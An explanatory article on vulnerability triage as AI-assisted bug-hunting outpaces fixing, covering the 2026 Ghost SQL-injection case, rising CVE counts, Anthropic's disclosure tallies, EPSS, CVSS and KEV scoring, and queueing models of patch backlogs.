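# Vulnerability triage when flaws are found faster than they can be fixed

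## What are vulnerability triage and fixing capacity?

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a defect that lets someone make a computer system do what its owner did not intend, such as handing private records to a stranger. Vulnerability triage is checking reports of flaws and deciding the order in which to handle them. Security teams do it because they usually know of more flaws than they can fix in a week. The number they can fix in a week is their fixing capacity, which depends on things like how many engineers know the code, how long the tests take to run and how often the company lets them restart important servers. A team's backlog is the confirmed flaws it has not yet fixed, and it grows when confirmed flaws arrive faster than the team can fix them.

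Finding flaws used to take slow, skilled work, which kept the number of reports down, but AI models have changed that. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advised security teams in *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) to plan for ten times as many findings over roughly the next two years. A finding is a reported flaw, whether or not anyone has confirmed it. The guide also describes triage itself as a bottleneck, because an expert has to look at each report before anyone can act on it.

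### The life of one flaw

*Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a common outline of what happens to a flaw, comes from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps people who find flaws work with software companies. Its six phases are discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation (producing a fix, ideally a software patch), public awareness, and deployment (installing the fix on running systems). A flaw in Ghost, an open-source program for publishing blogs and news sites, went through all six in the first half of 2026.

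Anthropic's public record of the case, *ANT-2026-69D8H6RP · tryghost/ghost*, gives the dates for the early steps. A researcher at Anthropic was using Claude to look for flaws in open-source software. On 15 February, Claude found that one function in Ghost inserted text from a visitor's web request, unchecked, into a command to the site's database. A visitor could word the request so that it added commands of their own, an attack called SQL injection. The database did not return its contents directly, but it returned an error when a guess about them was false and a normal answer when the guess was true, so a program could work them out one piece at a time.

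Claude had found the flaw, and the researcher confirmed it himself by running a program, written by Claude, against his own copy of Ghost. After about 2,600 requests, the program had obtained the administrator's email address, a scrambled form of the password and a secret key that gives full control of the site. He sent Ghost's maintainers a report that included the working attack. They acknowledged it the same day and released a corrected version on 16 February. A maintainer, which may be a company or one volunteer, looks after a piece of software and writes its fixes.

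The flaw was then published in OSV's *GHSA-w52v-v783-gw97* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws. The entry is dated 18 February and lists the affected versions and the one that fixes them. Installing the fix was then up to deployers, the people and organisations who run the software. Ghost said in its notice that it had already updated Ghost(Pro), its own hosting service, but everyone who ran Ghost on their own server had to install the new version. Ghost posted a warning in the program's administration screens, and affected copies emailed their owners. For anyone who could not update at once, Ghost offered a temporary rule to block the suspicious requests, but warned that it might also break legitimate ones.

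Many deployers did nothing. QiAnXin XLab's *Ghost CMS Mass Compromised via CVE-2026-26980, Now Fueling ClickFix Attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese security company detected attackers using the flaw on 7 May. The attackers stole administrators' keys and added code to the sites' articles. Readers then saw a fake "verify you are human" page with instructions that led them to install malware. XLab had counted 156 affected domains by 10 May and more than 700 a week later. Almost half were personal blogs or independent sites, where the deployer may well be one person who set up the software years ago. XLab wrote to the sites whose contact details it could find, and the vast majority never replied.

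The maintainers had needed one day, but the deployers had not all updated in the eighty days before XLab saw the first attack. Waiting also made more work for them, because the owner of a compromised site has to remove the planted code and replace the stolen key as well as update. A new version of Ghost does not clean up old articles. The Hacker News (2026), citing a later analysis by the security firm SicuraNext, reported that 17 of the compromised sites were on the latest version by late June.

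Ghost's maintainers were quick, but most findings wait longer, and they may wait before a maintainer hears of them. Anthropic sends many of Claude's findings to outside security firms, whose staff reproduce each one and write the report. In its public tally, Anthropic (2026) calls this human review the rate-limiting step. By 2 November 2026, the company had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source maintainers, who had released fixes for 629. The ratio will improve, since some of those reports were recent and patches take time, but it gives an idea of how much work maintainers can have waiting at one time.

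### Maintainers and deployers

Maintainers and deployers work through separate queues. The maintainers' queue holds reports that need checking and then a repair. The deployers' queue holds released fixes that still have to be installed on particular machines. CERT/CC's table of who does what includes prioritisation in both queues, with vendors ranking reports for a response and deployers ranking fixes for installation.

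Maintainers and deployers know different things when they rank flaws. Ghost's maintainers could judge from the code how bad the flaw was, but they could not see which of the thousands of copies held anything worth stealing. A university's IT department knows which of its servers face the internet, but until a fix exists, it can only block traffic or switch off the affected software. Each fix that a maintainer releases adds a job to the queue of every deployer of that software, so if AI helped maintainers write patches ten times faster, the deployers' queues would grow.

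Deployers were already behind on fixes. For the 2026 edition of its yearly study of data breaches, the telecoms company Verizon looked at how more than 13,000 organisations had dealt with flaws that attackers were known to be using. The organisations fully fixed 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, CyberScoop reports. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon's analysts blamed "too many vulnerabilities and not enough time". AI-assisted bug-hunting doesn't explain the decline, because the data predate its surge, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

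Counting the work in either queue is hard because one job can close many flaws. Mozilla patched 271 flaws in its Firefox browser that were found with help from Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Open Source For You's *IBM Joins Project Glasswing Amid 10,000+ Flaw Discovery*. That could mean as many as 271 repairs for Mozilla's engineers, but a Firefox user can close a large batch of the flaws with one update.

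A count of flaws can also understate the work. In December 2025 the team behind React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, fixed a flaw that let an attacker hang a server with a single malicious request. The fix was incomplete, and React (2025) had to publish another, with a second identifier for much the same problem. Deployers who had updated promptly had to update again. A backlog of 500 flaws might therefore mean 30 updates for the people installing them, or it might include work that someone will have to do twice.

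### Identifiers, scores and lists

Most disclosed flaws in widely used software get a CVE, a shared public identifier. The flaw in Ghost, for example, is CVE-2026-26980. Many findings never get a CVE, though. Those 5,087 reports from Anthropic had led to only 230 CVE records by early November, partly because some maintainers ship a fix without publishing an advisory.

An exploit is a program or technique that makes use of a flaw. The Anthropic researcher had one for Ghost on the day of discovery, but a flaw is exploited in the wild only when real attackers have used it or tried to. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-26980* (2026), the official record of the Ghost flaw, the US cybersecurity agency CISA marked exploitation as "none" on 20 February. It also noted, correctly as it turned out, that an attacker could automate the attack and would gain total control.

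Teams that have to rank flaws mostly lean on two scores and a list:

- **CVSS**, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates technical severity from 0 to 10. The published advisory gives the Ghost flaw 9.4. Anthropic's own report had put it at 9.1, so even careful people can score one flaw differently.
- **EPSS**, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, is "a daily estimate of the probability of exploitation activity being observed" in the next 30 days, in the words of Empirical Security's *EPSS Model*, from the company that runs it. SonicWall, a security vendor, quotes a score of 32.74% for the Ghost flaw, which places it in about the top 1% of all CVEs.
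- **KEV**, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, is CISA's list of flaws that attackers have already used. CISA started it in 2021, as SecurityWeek recounts, and CISA (2026) adds a flaw only if it has a CVE, evidence of exploitation and clear guidance on what to do about it.

People often confuse these measures. Empirical Security's *EPSS* notes that many practitioners expect a high CVSS score to mean that attackers will probably use the flaw, although the CVSS documentation is clear that the score does not measure this. Attackers may ignore a severe flaw, perhaps because hardly anyone runs the software. A KEV listing is solid evidence that a flaw is dangerous, but it comes only after somebody has been attacked. EPSS and KEV also cover only flaws that have a CVE, so they are of little use to a maintainer with new, unpublished reports. That maintainer can still use CVSS, which anyone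 can apply to a flaw before publication, as Anthropic did with the one in Ghost.

### Effort, coverage and efficiency

Three measures are commonly used to judge how well a rule ranks flaws. They go back at least to *Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System* (Roytman and Jacobs, 2019), and the developers of EPSS still use them. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* acknowledges that two of them are the statistical measures precision and recall under new names.

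Suppose a company has 1,000 flaws and attackers will exploit 40 of them, but nobody knows which 40. The company adopts a rule, such as fixing every flaw with an EPSS score above some threshold, and the rule selects 100 flaws. Thirty of those turn out to be among the 40.

| | Attackers exploit it | Attackers never do | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule selects it | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Rule leaves it | 10 | 890 | 900 |
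| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Effort is the share of all flaws that the rule selects, 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the rule selects, 30 out of 40, or 75%. Efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit, 30 out of 100, or 30%.

Efficiency equals coverage times the share of all flaws that attackers exploit, divided by effort. In this example, that is 0.75 × 0.04 ÷ 0.10 = 0.30. So when attackers exploit only a small fraction of flaws, any rule that selects many of them will be inefficient, however good its coverage. Fixing all 1,000 flaws gives perfect coverage but an efficiency of 4%. Picking 100 at random would catch about four of the exploited flaws, while the rule in the example catches 30.

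Capacity limits effort. If the company can fix only 50 of the 100 flaws the rule selects before attacks begin, and takes them in no particular order, it should expect to catch about 15 of the 40, so its real coverage is 37.5%. The usual figures don't reflect this, because they count a flaw as caught once the rule selects it, whether or not anyone has installed the fix. A rule of "fix everything that CVSS rates 9 or above" would have selected the Ghost flaw in February and been counted as a success, but site owners who had not updated by May would still have lost their keys.

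US policy now leans towards choosing which flaws to fix first. In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws rapidly and defer lower-risk ones. The ranking depends on whether the system is exposed, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether attackers can automate the exploit and how much control they would gain. On the figures above, the case for this approach looks very strong, because it gives three quarters of the protection for a tenth of the work.

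But the work may not shrink by nine tenths. If one update closes fifty flaws, a deployer saves no work by choosing three of them, and with automatic updates on, installing everything may take less work than deciding the order. Anthropic's guide recommends both ranking flaws by KEV and EPSS and automating installation wherever an outage would be tolerable. Ranking by prediction also assumes that the predictions are right and come before the attack, and CISA warns that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and exploitation of the flaw it fixes. It is therefore unclear whether choosing well still beats fixing everything fast when flaws are found faster than they can be fixed.

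## How many flaws are being found, and how many are being fixed?

Nobody counts every flaw found or every flaw fixed. The CVE catalogue is the usual proxy for the number found. Records of fixes are only partial, and the most detailed one covers the flaws that Anthropic reports to open-source maintainers.

### CVEs published each year

The catalogue gained roughly 40,000 CVEs in 2024 and 48,185 in 2025, a record at the time, according to the security company Trend Micro (2026). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives two counts for 2026: 100,222 on 13 November from VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, and 97,664 the next morning from the tracking site CVE.ICU. Both are more than twice the total for 2025. Monthly disclosures also rose during 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google's threat researchers, whose figures are reported in *Google* (Greig,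 2026), an article for the news site The Record.

In February, FIRST, an international association of security teams, forecast a median of 59,427 CVEs for the year, with a wide 90% interval of 30,012 to 117,673, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026). The median still looked accurate at the end of April. Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) counts 20,293 CVEs in the first four months, about a third of 59,427. (Gamblin, who works on FIRST's forecasts, reported a 46% overshoot, but against a lower February figure of 43,757.) He projected 65,632 for the full year, and APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) gives FIRST's own mid-year figure as about 66,000. By mid-November the actual total was already about 50% higher than these full-year projections. If CVEs keep coming at August's rate, the year will end at around 117,000, almost exactly at the top of the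 February interval.

### How much of the rise comes from AI

The catalogue can grow without people finding flaws faster. Gamblin traced most of the early growth to two organisations that issue CVEs. GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, issued 4,313 in the first four months of 2026, up from 785 in the same months of 2025, as it worked through flaws it had already listed under its own identifiers. VulnCheck, which can issue CVEs for flaws that no other organisation has claimed, went from 26 to 837. Gamblin put AI-found flaws at under 1% of the total and concluded that there was no "vulnerability explosion" and that organisations were just adding flaws people already knew about.

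Six months later Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI was driving "a majority of what we're seeing", as Cornelißen reports. Gamblin and Bressers can both be right, because most of the growth came after April. Gamblin's projection, based on data that already included GitHub's catching up, implies about 56,000 CVEs by mid-November. CVE.ICU counted about 41,000 more. That surplus is a little over half of the CVEs published since the end of April, which fits Bressers's "majority" quite well.

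The argument is indirect, though. GitHub may have sped up since April, and more people may have been looking for flaws, with or without AI. CVE records don't have to name the tool that found the flaw, so nobody can count AI's share directly from them.

Some evidence does point to a real jump in the number of flaws being found. In *Disclosed CVEs*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Emberson (2026) counted about 1,300 high- or critical-severity CVEs from notable organisations in June. That is roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos, the Anthropic model that found the Firefox flaws. GitHub's old advisories can hardly account for the increase. Across the whole catalogue, however, Trend Micro reports that the share of flaws rated critical has roughly halved, so much of the added volume is probably minor.

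VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 CVEs up to 9 November, only about 0.5% of the year's total. The rest of the AI-driven rise comes from many researchers and firms searching code with AI tools. But the CVE catalogue leaves out most of what those tools find. Anthropic reports that Claude models had flagged 37,966 suspected flaws in open-source code by 2 November, and hardly any of these have a CVE.

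### What maintainers fix

Fixes are harder to count, since a maintainer who repairs a flaw doesn't have to tell anyone. The fullest public record comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026. It gave about fifty organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model not released to the public, to search their own software for flaws. In the first month, these partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also ran the model over more than a thousand open-source projects and began publishing a tally of the results.

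The table compares the first tally, which Anthropic published on 22 May, with the 2 November tally. A candidate is anything Claude suspects is a flaw, before any person has checked it.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Average rise per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 638 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 149 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 | 23 |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 | 126 |

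The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Anthropic sent out reports more than six times as fast as patches came back. The 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, up from 281 in May, so the average project now has six or seven of Anthropic's reports outstanding, in addition to any from other people.

The rate of patching barely moved. Around the end of August, the tally stood at 421 patches, according to Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Maintainers had patched about 24 flaws a week since May, and they patched about 21 a week from then until November, although Anthropic was sending many more reports. One would expect this from people who were already giving all the time they had, as some of them told Anthropic they were. A few asked it to slow down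 because they needed more time to design patches. On average, a flaw of high or critical severity took two weeks to patch.

### Why the patched share is too low

A share of 12% makes maintainers look slower than they are. By convention, whoever finds a flaw gives the maintainer 90 days before publishing the details. If a patch comes out sooner, the finder usually waits about another 45 days so that users can install it. A report sent in October isn't late if it has no patch by 2 November. Anthropic also keeps a public ledger with one entry per finding. At the start of September, Garrity counted about 2,300 entries in it, 202 of them fixed and 2,096 reported but not confirmed fixed. If the ledger was roughly complete, more than half of the 5,087 reports were less than ten weeks old in November.

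The 90 days can't explain everything, however. By 22 May, more than five months before 2 November, 1,596 flaws had been reported. Even if all 629 known patches were for those flaws, which is surely too generous an assumption, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them.

The true figure must be somewhat higher, because maintainers sometimes fix flaws without giving notice. Anthropic has Claude search for these patches, but the company said in May that it was probably missing some.

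Other reports will never lead to a patch. A maintainer may agree that a bug is real but decline to fix it, for example because no attacker could normally reach that code. Anthropic still counts such a bug as a true positive. It also sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without the usual outside check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for the raw findings. It warns that these reports may include false alarms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a patch as one that landed after the report was sent, so flaws that maintainers had already fixed are not counted as patched. Garrity found 18 such cases among the entries whose details were public.

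### What Schneier and VulnCheck doubt

The security writer Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the May numbers. In Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he welcomed the finds but thought it "weird" that almost none had been patched, and wrote that there was "something fishy about the data". His main complaint was that Anthropic released so few details that outsiders had to take its word. He also rejected the claim that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models.

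Anthropic doesn't publish unpatched flaws because doing so would help attackers. Instead, for each finding, it publishes a hash in its ledger, a short string computed from the full report that nobody can turn back into the report. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic publishes the report, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that the text hasn't changed. Readers can then verify those findings, but for the thousands still sealed they have only Anthropic's totals.

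Anthropic's disclosure ledger listed fewer fixed flaws than the company announced. In June, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) found 27 fixed entries in the ledger, when Anthropic was announcing 88 patched flaws with public advisories. It also found ten entries that had passed the 90-day limit with their details still sealed. By September the ledger had 202 fixed entries and Anthropic's tally had 421. Some of that gap probably comes from patched flaws whose details Anthropic withholds while the disclosure window is still open. Garrity suspected that AI had helped to compile the ledger and that nobody had reviewed it properly.

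Garrity also asked how Anthropic's claimed true-positive rate of 91.4% squared with its having withdrawn 245 entries and marked two as duplicates, more than it had recorded as fixed. Anthropic has since explained that it also withdraws an entry when it edits the report, because the edit produces a new hash, which requires a new entry. Withdrawals are therefore a poor measure of false alarms. Duplicates turned out to be a bigger problem than Garrity's count suggested. In November Anthropic lowered some of its totals after finding that many of the flaws it had reported were the same as others on its own list. Maintainers had presumably spent time on those reports.

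Garrity also doubted the severity ratings. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Anthropic's own figures from May also suggest overrating, since outside reviewers confirmed a high or critical rating for 62.4% of the flaws Mythos had rated that way. Part of the gap comes from selection, because Anthropic first sends out the findings that look worst, which favors Claude's overestimates as well as the flaws that really are severe. A maintainer who leaves a "critical" report for next month may therefore have judged it correctly.

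This means that a count of 4,458 unpatched reports overstates the danger, by an amount nobody outside Anthropic can work out yet, but maintainers are still falling behind. Schneier seems to have stopped doubting the surge. In a November post, *AI Vulnerability Finding* (Schneier, 2026), he quoted a startled comment about the number of critical bugs found in the past month and added, "It is a new world out there."

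### What deployers fix

Deployers have no tally like Anthropic's. The closest equivalent is Verizon's study of flaws that attackers were known to be using, which reports that 26% were fully fixed and that the median time to a complete fix was 43 days. If about three quarters of the flaws were never fully fixed, that median must cover only the ones that were, and the usual wait was longer. However, a full fix presumably means one on every affected machine, so an organisation that updated 99 of its 100 servers would be counted as not having fixed the flaw.

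In 2019 Kenna Security, which sold software for ranking flaws, and the research firm Cyentia Institute estimated that organisations of all sizes typically closed about one in ten of all their open flaws each month. At that rate a company would need six to seven months to halve its list, even if nobody found a new flaw. The estimate was made before AI tools were finding flaws in bulk and before automatic updates were as common as they are now, so it is not a reliable guide to 2026.

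Twice as many CVEs may not mean twice as much work for deployers. According to APNIC, FIRST's forecasters argue that it doesn't, because software companies had been putting more fixes into each release without releasing more often, so the number of updates to install had stayed about the same. Consistent with this, Anthropic reports that one release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. The forecasters advise deployers to plan for growth in the software they run and to pay less attention to the CVE count.

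The advice depends on companies keeping to their old release schedules, but Anthropic is urging them to ship fixes faster. Bigger releases also make delay riskier. A deployer who takes 43 days to install a release with five times as many fixes leaves five times as many published flaws open for those 43 days, even though installing it takes the same work.

### The slowest step

Work on a flaw can be held up at confirming it, writing a fix or installing the fix. At Anthropic's end, the delay seems to be in confirmation. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates, about one in six, and had confirmed 94% of the ones they reviewed as real. In June, Garrity calculated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to send out its backlog at its pace up to then. Since then, new candidates have appeared more than four times as fast as reports have gone out.

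But the same firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, and only 1,862 of these had been reported to maintainers. Some of the others didn't need reporting because they were already known. Anthropic blames limited capacity for the rest, and its teams decide whom to contact partly by how many reports a maintainer already has. So at least some confirmed flaws are waiting because maintainers are busy, and adding reviewers would not shorten that wait.

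Maintainers also have to check the reports they receive, which takes time even when they confirm no flaw. Mythos reported five vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used program for transferring files, and curl's maintainer confirmed one. Still, by November maintainers had responded to 3,635 of Anthropic's reports, and Anthropic knew of only 629 patches. So the longest wait in open-source projects seems to come after the maintainer has read the report.

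Companies can fix flaws much faster in code they own. In May Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that searches a company's own code for flaws and proposes repairs, and in three weeks its customers patched over 2,100 flaws with it. That is about 700 a week, against 23 a week for the open-source reports. Anthropic attributes the difference to open source's reliance on volunteers, who do most of the repairs and have to go through the disclosure process with an outsider. The comparison slightly favors the companies, since they chose what to scan and may have begun with the easy repairs. But if AI can draft repairs that quickly, open-source projects are probably held up by a shortage of people who know the project well enough to tell whether a change is right, rather than by the time it takes to write patches.

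Installation is the slowest step for the flaws that do the most harm. A patch usually exists by the time a flaw appears in KEV. If Verizon's figures are right, organisations still fail to fully install the patches for about three quarters of these flaws, and writing patches faster would not help with those.

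## What happens to a backlog when flaws arrive faster than they are fixed?

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate how long a flaw will wait for its fix from two rates. The arrival rate, λ, is the number of confirmed flaws that reach a team in a month. The capacity, μ, is the number the team can fix in a month when it always has work to do. The load, ρ, is λ divided by μ, so a team that receives 90 flaws a month and can fix 100 has a load of 0.9. At a load of 1 or more, the team is overloaded and its backlog has no stable size.

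### Below full load

A team with spare capacity still has a backlog, because flaws arrive irregularly and some take longer to fix than others. Little's law connects the size of the backlog with the time flaws spend in it:

L = λW

Here L is the average number of open flaws and W is the average time from a flaw's arrival to its fix. If 90 flaws arrive each month and each stays open for a tenth of a month, then nine are open on average. The law holds for practically any pattern of arrivals, any mix of long and short jobs and any order of work, as long as the queue is stable.

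Working out W itself takes more assumptions. The simplest model, which queueing theorists call M/M/1, has one team that handles one job at a time. Flaws arrive at random and independently of each other. Job times follow an exponential distribution, which means that the time a job still needs doesn't depend on how long the team has already spent on it. A new flaw then finds L others ahead of it on average. Each of those needs 1/μ of a month, and so does the new one, so W = (L + 1)/μ. Putting λW in place of L and solving for W gives

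W = 1/(μ − λ)

The average time therefore depends on the gap between capacity and arrivals. For a team that can fix 100 flaws in a 30-day month, it comes out like this:

| Arrivals a month | Load | Average time to fix | Average number open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.6 days | 1 |
| 80 | 0.80 | 1.5 days | 4 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 3 days | 9 |
| 95 | 0.95 | 6 days | 19 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 30 days | 99 |

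Going from 90 arrivals to 99 adds 10% to the work and makes the average time ten times longer. The team can't save idle hours from a quiet week for a later burst of reports, and at a load of 0.99 it has hardly any quiet weeks in which to catch up. A manager who looks only at how busy the team is would see little difference between the last two rows.

### Above full load

If 150 flaws a month reach the same team, the backlog grows by 50 a month and reaches 600 after a year. In a first-come queue, a flaw that arrives at that point has 600 others ahead of it and waits six months. After two years the wait is a year. The formula for W no longer applies, because it assumes a stable queue and would give a negative time. Instead, the wait is the length of the overload so far multiplied by ρ − 1, which is 0.5 here.

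The team fixes 100 flaws a month throughout, so its output looks unchanged even as the backlog grows. Long waits would also continue after the overload ended. If arrivals fell back to 90 a month after that first year, the backlog of 600 would shrink by only ten flaws a month and take five years to clear.

Anthropic's tally of reports to open-source maintainers looks like overload, since reports went out more than six times as fast as patches came back. At the pace of patching since May, the reports without a known patch would take 3.7 years to clear if they all needed one and all the projects worked as a single team. In fact, some reports need no patch, and each project has its own queue, so one may be up to date while another is years behind.

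### Why a few long jobs make everyone wait

Exponential job times are convenient, but real fixes may be much more uneven. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula allows for any distribution of job times. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, write it as a product of three terms:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average job time

The wait is the time from a job's arrival until the team starts on it. The congestion term, ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the load, is 9 at a load of 0.9. The term c² accounts for how uneven the job times are, and equals their variance divided by the square of their average. It is 0 if all jobs take the same time and 1 if job times follow an exponential distribution.

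The team with 90 arrivals a month and a capacity of 100 takes an average of 0.3 days per job. If every job took exactly that long, the average wait before work starts would be 1.35 days. With exponential job times it is 2.7 days, and adding the 0.3 days of work gives the three days in the table. If 99 jobs in 100 take 0.2 days and the other takes 10.2 days, the average job still takes 0.3 days and the team can still fix 100 flaws a month, but c² rises to 11 and the average wait to 16.2 days.

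The rare long jobs take up a third of the team's working time, so a new flaw has a good chance of arriving during one. In more extreme cases, a small minority of jobs can take up most of the team's time, as the textbook *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) explains. *Mitigating long queues and waiting times with service resetting* (2021) describes how, in a first-come, first-served queue, everything that arrives after a very large job has to wait for it.

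A long job can be a difficult repair or a quick fix that goes wrong and comes back. Bartolucci and Vivo see the second as a danger of using AI. If AI drafts the work and a person checks it, the typical job gets shorter, but the person misses some errors, which take a long time to correct later. The average job time can then fall while the average wait rises.

The busier a team is, the more unevenness it can tolerate in exchange for faster fixes. Suppose AI halves the average human time per fix. By Bartolucci and Vivo's condition, waits still get shorter unless 1 + c² grows more than 22-fold for a team that started at a load of 0.9, or more than about fivefold for one that started at 0.3. So a busy team gains from AI drafts even if they cause a fair amount of rework. An overloaded team needs its load to fall below 1, and rework counts towards the load. With 150 arrivals and a capacity of 100,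 AI drafts that halve the human time per fix would be enough only if they covered more than two thirds of the fixes.

Their model also predicts that reviewers with a long queue will check less, because each hour of checking delays everything behind it.

### Do real backlogs behave like queues?

Several researchers fitted queue models to security records in 2026. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) used ARVO, a public dataset of flaws that Google's automated testing service found in open-source C and C++ projects. The dataset gives the report and fix dates of 4,410 flaws in 260 projects from December 2016 to May 2024.

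Reports came in bursts, and the fixing times were heavy-tailed, meaning that very long ones were far more common than under an exponential distribution. Yun and colleagues measured how well each distribution fit the data by KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For fixing times in the first 64 weeks, the exponential distribution scored 1.34 and the best heavy-tailed one scored 0.42. For the gaps between reports, the scores were 1.31 and 0.77.

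No single queue model described the whole period, so the researchers divided it into stretches, each with its own arrival pattern, number of workers and capacity. The combined model reproduced the distribution of backlog sizes with a divergence of 0.107, compared with 0.106 from resampling the real data. That is a very close fit, but a model with so many adjustable parts should fit well, and the researchers tested it on the same data they used to build it.

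Yun and colleagues put the tail's exponent between 2 and 3, which in theory gives the distribution infinite variance. If these were the times one team spent on each job, c² in the formula above would also be infinite, and the average wait would have no finite value even at a low load. In practice no fix takes forever, and a project with many developers can carry on while one of them is stuck, but averages from a few months of data would be unreliable. Yun and colleagues also prove that such a backlog has a long memory, meaning that the correlation between its size today and its size some months later fades very slowly, even if flaws arrive completely at random.

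But the "fixing time" in these data runs from report to fix, so it includes the time before anyone reads the report. The fitted model has 220 to 250 people working in parallel, while ARVO averages about 50 new flaws a month. If most of those people were busy, each would spend around four months on one flaw, which is surely waiting rather than work. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that assessing a report takes hours to days and that the fix is usually quick. The study therefore shows that some flaws stay open for a very long time, but it can't show that they take long to repair.

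A companion study, *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal, 2026), fitted the same kind of model to a large logistics company's security tickets from 2019 to 2025, and had staff records to check it against. These tickets also came in bursts. A faulty system change in 2019 raised the weekly number from around 200 to over 400, and the move to remote work in 2020 caused another spike. *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (Stucke, 2026) takes a similar approach to public issue trackers.

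The fit to the backlog was even closer, with a divergence of 0.054. From ticket dates alone, the model estimated 107 active staff in one stretch, when the company had 106, and 129 in another, when the records showed 120. Etcibasi and colleagues report errors of 4 to 9%, but their table shows that in one of the three stretches the model estimated the team could close 32.9 tickets a day when the records showed 23.6, which is 39% too high. They also dropped unresolved tickets, which probably removed some of the longest waits.

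Those records show that the company closed 33 tickets a day in 2019 and 15 a day after April 2020, although its staff shrank only from about 120 to 103. People may have become slower, but far fewer tickets were also coming in, which would reduce the number closed even if people worked just as fast. The number of fixes per month shows a team's capacity only when the team has more work than it can do. Open-source maintainers seem to have more reports from Anthropic than they can handle.

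Yun and colleagues also modeled a simpler queue in which attackers succeed more often when more flaws are open, and AI speeds up finding, fixing and attacking fourfold. The backlog stays the same size, but successful attacks rise fourfold, from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. If defenders don't speed up, the figure is 13.23. The rates are invented, but the example shows that risk can rise while the backlog holds steady, because four times as many flaws pass through it.

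### Fixes that need fixing

So far we have assumed that every fix removes one flaw for good. In practice a fix may be incomplete or break something else, as React's did, and the team then has to return to it. *Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026) measures how often this happens in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The paper is a working draft, and Beale says that Claude did the analysis and wrote nearly all of the text under his direction.

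Kernel developers conventionally tag a fix with the earlier change it repairs, which makes it possible to count how often fixes themselves needed fixing. For about 71,000 fixes from 2018 to 2023, Beale found 0.076 follow-up fixes per fix within two years, and he puts the figure at about 0.09 within five. Small fixes needed far fewer follow-ups than large ones, with an average of 0.023 for fixes of one or two lines and 0.35 for fixes of 81 to 160 lines.

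If each fix leads to R follow-ups, and each of those leads to R more, one flaw requires 1 + R + R² + … fixes in total, which adds up to 1/(1 − R). The load grows by the same factor:

ρ = λ × average work per fix ÷ (capacity × (1 − R))

With R at 0.09, the extra work is about 10%. An R of 0.5 would double the load, and at 1 the average flaw would lead to endless work. The kernel's R was far below 1 in 2025.

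The number of fixes jumped in 2026. After allowing for better tagging, Beale found that by the third quarter, code more than six months old was receiving fixes at about three times its historical rate. If this continues, he estimates that over five years R will rise to 0.17 and the total work will grow to two and a half times its earlier level. Nearly all of the increase comes from more flaws arriving, since the extra follow-ups add only about 10% to the work per flaw.

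Beale calculates that this would take a team from a load of 0.3 to 0.75 and raise the congestion term from 0.43 to 3, making the average wait seven times longer. He offers this only as an illustration, because nobody has measured the kernel's load. The result depends heavily on the starting load, and from 0.4 or more, the same 2.5-fold increase would put the team in overload.

The kernel's developers seem to have kept up so far. They merged three times as many fixes to older code between April and September 2026 as in the same months of 2025, and the median time from writing a fix to merging it hardly changed (4.8 days in 2025 and 5.2 since May). This was partly because new people joined. First-time contributors wrote 38% of the fixes to older code in the third quarter of 2026, up from 11% at the end of 2025. The capacity to fix flaws can therefore grow, and the AI tools that find flaws may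 also bring in people who can fix them.

One sign of strain, though, is that the share of these fixes with a recorded test fell from 12% to 7%, as one would expect if Bartolucci and Vivo are right about busy reviewers. Beale's data start when somebody writes a fix, so they don't include how long reports waited before that.

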